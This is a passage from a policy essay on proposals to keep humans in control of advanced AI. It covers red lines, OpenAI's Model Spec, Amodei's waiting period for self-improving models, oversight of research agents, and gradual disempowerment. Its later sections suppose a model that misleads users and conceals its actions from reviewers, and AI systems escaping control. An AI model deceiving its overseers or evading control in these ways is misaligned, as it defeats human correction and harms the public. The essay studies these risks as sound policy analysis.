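These reversals made the news, so the sample is biased towards scandals. Organisations can automate a decision to save money and later return it to people for the same reason, with little publicity either time. Some British employers, for instance, dropped automated recruitment simply because they no longer needed it.

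## Current proposals to reserve decisions from advanced AI

Illinois reserved one profession's work for people, keeping it from chatbots that were already on sale. Several recent proposals would keep people in charge of AI systems more capable than today's, including systems that might design their own successors. Some would reserve control in general, and others would reserve particular acts. Most do not specify what would happen to anyone who ignored them.

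### Human control and red lines

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that nations should rally behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Burnham fears a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails for the compact. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents, and independent experts should be able to check on them. AI should also be a force for good.

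If people could only step in, a machine's decision would stand until someone stopped it. Burnham did not name a decision that people must make, a person who must make it or a penalty. A bank whose program refuses loan applications that no employee has read still controls the program, because it can switch it off. Burnham's vagueness may be useful for now, since governments can agree on a principle before they argue about what it requires. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, is to publish details of possible international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

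The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly, is more specific. More than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree on limits, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. They offered examples and left the final list to governments. One would keep nuclear launch decisions from AI. Another would forbid systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, and a third would forbid any system that people could not immediately shut down if they lost control of it. A month before the deadline, Burnham was still calling for an international agreement.

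The limit on self-improvement gives a person the final say but does not specify how much one authorisation may cover. A manager could examine each change that a model proposes for its successor, or approve a year of changes with one signature. Cigna's doctors signed for 50 refusals at a time, but they had a list of what they were refusing, which a manager approving a year of changes in advance might not have.

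### OpenAI's rules for its own models

OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company revised on 29 October, describes how its models should behave and gives this duty to the models themselves. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". One of the Spec's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

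In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the spec's main passage: a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants, or what society should choose, "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". The model may tell a user who is about to send an angry email that they could regret it, but it should not treat that forecast as a decision the user has already made. The model must also support attempts to oversee it, correct it or shut it down.

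This resembles Moor's rule that computers should never choose basic goals. OpenAI had applied the same idea to itself in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. If models chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of the social good, the company would be judging moral questions for all their users.

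But the model respects the agency of whoever gives it instructions. When a bank uses a model to assess loans, that is the bank, and the applicant is a third party. Under the Spec, models should attend to the circumstances of people they affect, so the applicant may be treated more carefully, but the Spec gives the applicant no decision to make and nobody to appeal to. OpenAI also writes the rules, trains the models to follow them and can revise both. The Spec gives outsiders no way to impose a penalty if they think a model has broken it.

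### Amodei's proposals for AI that builds AI

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would give some of these decisions to the state. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted the release of models that failed high safety standards "blocked or reversed". By November he wanted the government to have power over companies' internal training and deployment as well. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines legislation for the most advanced developers, with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who have roughly the access of an employee. The government could "block both commercial model releases and internal frontier training/deployments" that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

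He also proposes a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, for any new model with "significantly greater capabilities". During this period, the developer could not use the model to "enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models". An agency could extend the period substantially.

| Proposal | What it reserves | Who decides | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK call | Control of AI in general | "Humans" | None named |
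| Red lines call | Examples, including nuclear launch and self-improvement | Governments draw the lines; a person authorises self-improvement | Left to governments |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | The user's own choices, and human oversight of the model | The user, within limits that OpenAI sets | None outside OpenAI |
| Amodei's power to block | Whether a dangerous model may go ahead | The government | The government can stop the release, training or internal use |
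| Amodei's waiting period | Research to improve capabilities, from the newest model only | The company, once the wait is over | For legislators to set |

None of these proposals includes a right to human review on request, which the GDPR gives to people affected by some automated decisions. The proposals are meant to prevent harm that would affect everyone at once, and it would be hard for an individual to appeal against a training run. Enforcement would therefore depend on governments or the companies themselves.

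### What a waiting period would do

Amodei supports a waiting period because he sees AI self-improvement as a matter of degree. For years, companies have used AI to speed up the calculations on their chips and to write code for filtering data. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, and that successor the next one, without human intervention or understanding. AI cannot do this yet, but he thinks it may be able to soon and that allowing it would be dangerous.

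If a company finished a new model on 1 March, under a 60-day wait it could not use that model to improve the capabilities of later ones until 30 April. During the wait, the company could keep using its previous model for the same research. The wait would therefore give people two months to study the newest model before it could affect the next one, but it would not return AI research to them.

A company might also avoid the wait by improving its model in small steps, none of which counted as "significantly greater" than the last. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that under Anthropic's own version of the wait, staff can still use the new model for safety and security work. That is sensible, because they need good tools to find its faults, but research that makes a model easier to direct may also make it more capable.

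In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, if applied to every improvement, however small, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He stresses that both figures are very uncertain. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, as an experiment. If the company kept to it throughout, Lifland estimates that the delays would be about two weeks for AI research and four weeks for white-collar work.

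The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to pressure on Anthropic from investors and rivals. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes that a runaway process might take six more generations of Anthropic's models. A 14-day wait for each generation would total 84 days.

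Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause as soon as possible, then try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. He expects making the risks very small to take many years, far longer than the American lead.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already asked why the head of the company winning the race should set its speed. His objection applies fully to the 14 days, which Anthropic chose for itself and can change, but less to a law that gives the power to an agency. Lifland expects the agency to face contested judgement calls, because the science of risk assessment is still poor, but he supports giving it the power because he trusts companies even less to weigh public risks against their own benefits. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns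 that nobody has yet worked out what pacing means in practice. He expects policymakers to turn to a flawed version later if nobody does so soon.

### Which research decisions people still make

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described the division of work inside one of these companies, where people still choose what to investigate and which findings to follow up, and "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". A November report in the same series, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated how much the company's agents do unaided. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures.

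| Time the task would take a person | Completed without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates in October ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. These figures cover only work that someone had already chosen to hand to an agent, not decisions about what to investigate, so they are consistent with OpenAI's claim that people set the priorities.

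But the division is less secure than claimed. The agents do best at monitoring training runs, which means watching for signs that something has gone wrong, and that is much of what a manager needs to know before pausing a run. If an agent watches overnight and reports in the morning that all is well, the manager may keep the final say over pausing while the agent has done most of the weighing.

Time for review is also shrinking. By September, OpenAI was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, rightly warns that this measures running time, not discoveries. The ratio still limits supervision, because a researcher who did nothing else all day would have about 19 minutes to check each hour of an agent's work. Much of that work may need less time, since a test can show whether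 code runs, but tests are less help in choosing which result deserves a follow-up.

### The four causes applied to two proposals

Capability explains more of the change in AI research than it did in medicine. Agents roughly doubled their success on the shorter tasks in seven months, and OpenAI's researchers gave them more work over the same period, without a delay like the one that followed the Leeds study. The company did not wait for the agents to match its staff, even though they still failed at more than half of those tasks in October. It could delegate this early because a failed attempt usually wastes only some computing time and a researcher can try again.

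OpenAI handed work to its research agents to save time, as the Pentagon did with Maven. Saving money does not explain the decision. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. The heaviest users ran up as much as $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). OpenAI's own cost of running the agents is presumably lower, but they were clearly not a cheap replacement for salaries. A waiting period would give up the time saved, so a rule that binds every competitor is much easier to keep than a private promise.

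Liability has hardly restrained this work, because an AI company needs no outsider's consent before an agent edits its training code. A hospital, by contrast, wanted someone to accept responsibility before a machine diagnosed its patients. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants to keep existing liability law alongside new regulation, so that companies pay for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care. The maker of IDx-DR accepted more liability than this, since under Amodei's approach the injured person would have to show carelessness. Mowshowitz considers liability vital but insufficient, which must be right for the worst outcomes, because no company could compensate everyone for a permanent loss of control.

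Human control over these decisions could then weaken gradually, even while they remain formally reserved. OpenAI openly aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so the main direction is deliberate policy. But managers could begin to read only the agents' summaries without anyone announcing the change.

The Model Spec's rule against substituting the model's judgement for the user's does not depend on the model being worse at judging, so better models are no reason to drop it. Mowshowitz takes OpenAI's position to be that AI will outperform people, and that it should warn them when they are being foolish and then let them be foolish. Convenience is a greater threat to the rule. A user who finds that the model's advice about emails, money and doctors is nearly always good may stop considering the alternatives, and so make very few choices even though the model respects every one.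 OpenAI also earns money when customers delegate more, so it has little reason beyond its own principles to discourage this.

### Whether objections survive better machines

If people object to automation because machines do a job badly, their objections should fade as the machines improve. In 2025 James Riley and Simon Friis of Harvard Business School tested this in *Performance or Principle*, a survey in which Americans gave 23,570 ratings of 940 occupations. Respondents supported automating 30% of the occupations with the AI available then. When asked about an AI that outperformed people at lower cost, they supported automating 58%.

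Respondents found automation morally repugnant for 12% of occupations, including caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership, even if a machine could do the work better. For about another 30%, they were still unwilling to accept automation but opposed it less firmly. Weizenbaum's claim that some work should stay human whatever machines can do therefore has public support, but only for a small share of occupations.

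The jobs that people protected mostly involve caring for someone else. The proposals for advanced AI concern research laboratories and the general direction of society, where people are less likely to feel this kind of moral objection. Someone who feels strongly about a robot priest may not care at all which program monitors a training run.

A survey also records what people say about a hypothetical machine. Therapy was among the protected occupations, yet many people already take their worries to chatbots. They may see no contradiction in wanting human therapists to exist while talking to a machine themselves. Respondents also judged whole occupations, while institutions have usually automated one decision at a time. Someone who would never accept an AI judge might accept a bail score, then a recommendation based on it, and then an AI-drafted order.

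### Gradual disempowerment

The computer scientist Jan Kulveit and five colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of society through many such steps, even if no AI seized power or wanted it.

"Gradual Disempowerment" begins with the reasons economies, governments and cultures serve human interests as well as they do. People influence these systems deliberately by voting, buying and protesting. The systems also depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so a government that mistreats everyone it depends on puts itself at risk. If AI can do the work, raise the revenue and fight, these systems will need people less, and people will lose some of the protection that being needed gave them.

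Competition pushes people to hand decisions to AI. Suppose managers at ten companies set prices and choose suppliers. One company hands these decisions to an AI, reacts faster and sells for 5% less. The other nine may all prefer that managers decide at every company, but each loses customers until it hands over the decisions too. A country that keeps slow human deliberation may face similar pressure from a rival that lets AI decide.

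The losses also reinforce each other. Companies that depend less on workers can spend more on influencing the law, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to those that live on oil revenue and can neglect their people. By the time the harm is obvious, voters and workers might no longer have enough influence to undo it. The proposed remedies include requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but those who adopt such limits give up some of AI's benefits, so competition discourages this remedy too.

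One reply is that people can have power without working. Pensioners own shares, vote and often get their way. If people owned the AI companies, they could get rich even if machines made every business decision. This works for people who own a lot, as long as the state keeps enforcing their ownership. But most people own little, and would depend on a government that no longer needed them for much.

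A second reply is that AI could help people keep their influence. If everyone had an AI adviser that was really on their side, it could warn them that they were losing influence and help them organise. This would make drift much easier to notice, but it would not end the competition, because each of the nine companies above already understands its position well. The companies need an agreement they can enforce, and the owners of the best advisers might prefer that they not reach one.

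Competition for recruits can also encourage restraint. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei tells them to mention it to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible for practices that are visible and easy to adopt. It is less plausible for the 14-day wait, and so far his company has adopted less than a quarter of the shortest period he recommends for everyone.

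A more basic objection is that people can give up decisions without losing anything they care about. A borrower who gets a fair loan from a formula is better off than one whom a prejudiced officer refuses, and Huq would add that it matters more whether a decision is accurate than whether a human makes it. But someone still has to choose what the formulas are for. If machines decided well but people could no longer change the goals, society would depend on those goals staying good.

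### Arguments against learning from this history

Almost every system in the earlier cases was a narrow tool, like MYCIN or a credit scorecard. General agents can collect evidence, carry out the decision and move on to the next task, so the practical obstacles that kept doctors diagnosing for decades may not last long. The earlier cases could therefore be a poor guide to how fast the lists of reserved decisions will change.

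Unlike a bank's scorecard, an advanced AI model might also try to mislead its users. According to Faisal, the AI Security Institute told Burnham in a letter that there are "no known methods" for making sure that a model always behaves as its developers intend. Automation bias is already a problem when a machine's errors are accidental. If a machine might conceal what it was doing, a reviewer would be checking evidence that the machine had helped to choose, and calculations about review would no longer hold, because they assume that errors are accidental.

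The earlier cases are also a biased sample, since the best known are scandals. Thousands of automated decisions have probably worked well enough that nobody wrote about them. The sample may also miss failures, because harm to scattered people who never learn of the program leaves little trace. Famous cases therefore can't show how often handing over a decision is a mistake.

The most important difference may be whether society can recover. Australia and England could undo much of the harm from Robodebt and the 2020 exam grades because their courts, press and ministers could still act. If AI systems escaped control, or if people lost influence in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe, those institutions might be unable to act, and society might not get the chance to learn from the failure.

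### Arguments for learning from it

The incentives to delegate look much the same for advanced AI as for earlier systems. A laboratory racing its rivals has the same reason to delegate as a lender whose competitors had begun to answer loan applications within minutes. The people in charge can keep their titles and still sign the decisions while the machine does more of the work. When something goes wrong, the maker can say that the user decided, and the user can say that the tool was faulty. These incentives exist whether the machine is narrow or general, and if anything, a general agent extends them to more decisions.

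The proposed rules, like older ones, depend on terms that can be read narrowly. European lawyers have had to interpret "solely" for about thirty years. Lawyers would have to do the same with "control", "explicit" and "significantly greater", and companies would have strong reasons to favour the narrowest reading. Banks, employers and insurers have already exploited the difficulty that Leicht sees in putting pacing into practice.

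AI research is in some ways easier to regulate than lending or hiring. Amodei's rules would apply to a small number of companies, while an employment regulator oversees many thousands of employers. The largest decisions are also rare, which makes them more like nuclear launches than loans. A company starts a major training run a few times a year at most, so paying people to consider each one for a month would cost little compared with the run itself, though the company would also lose that time.

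Each of those rare decisions depends on thousands of small ones, such as which experiment to run, which result to trust and which warning to pass on. AI agents already make some of these small decisions. Even if a law required a named person to approve every training run, the approval might rest on research that no person had examined.
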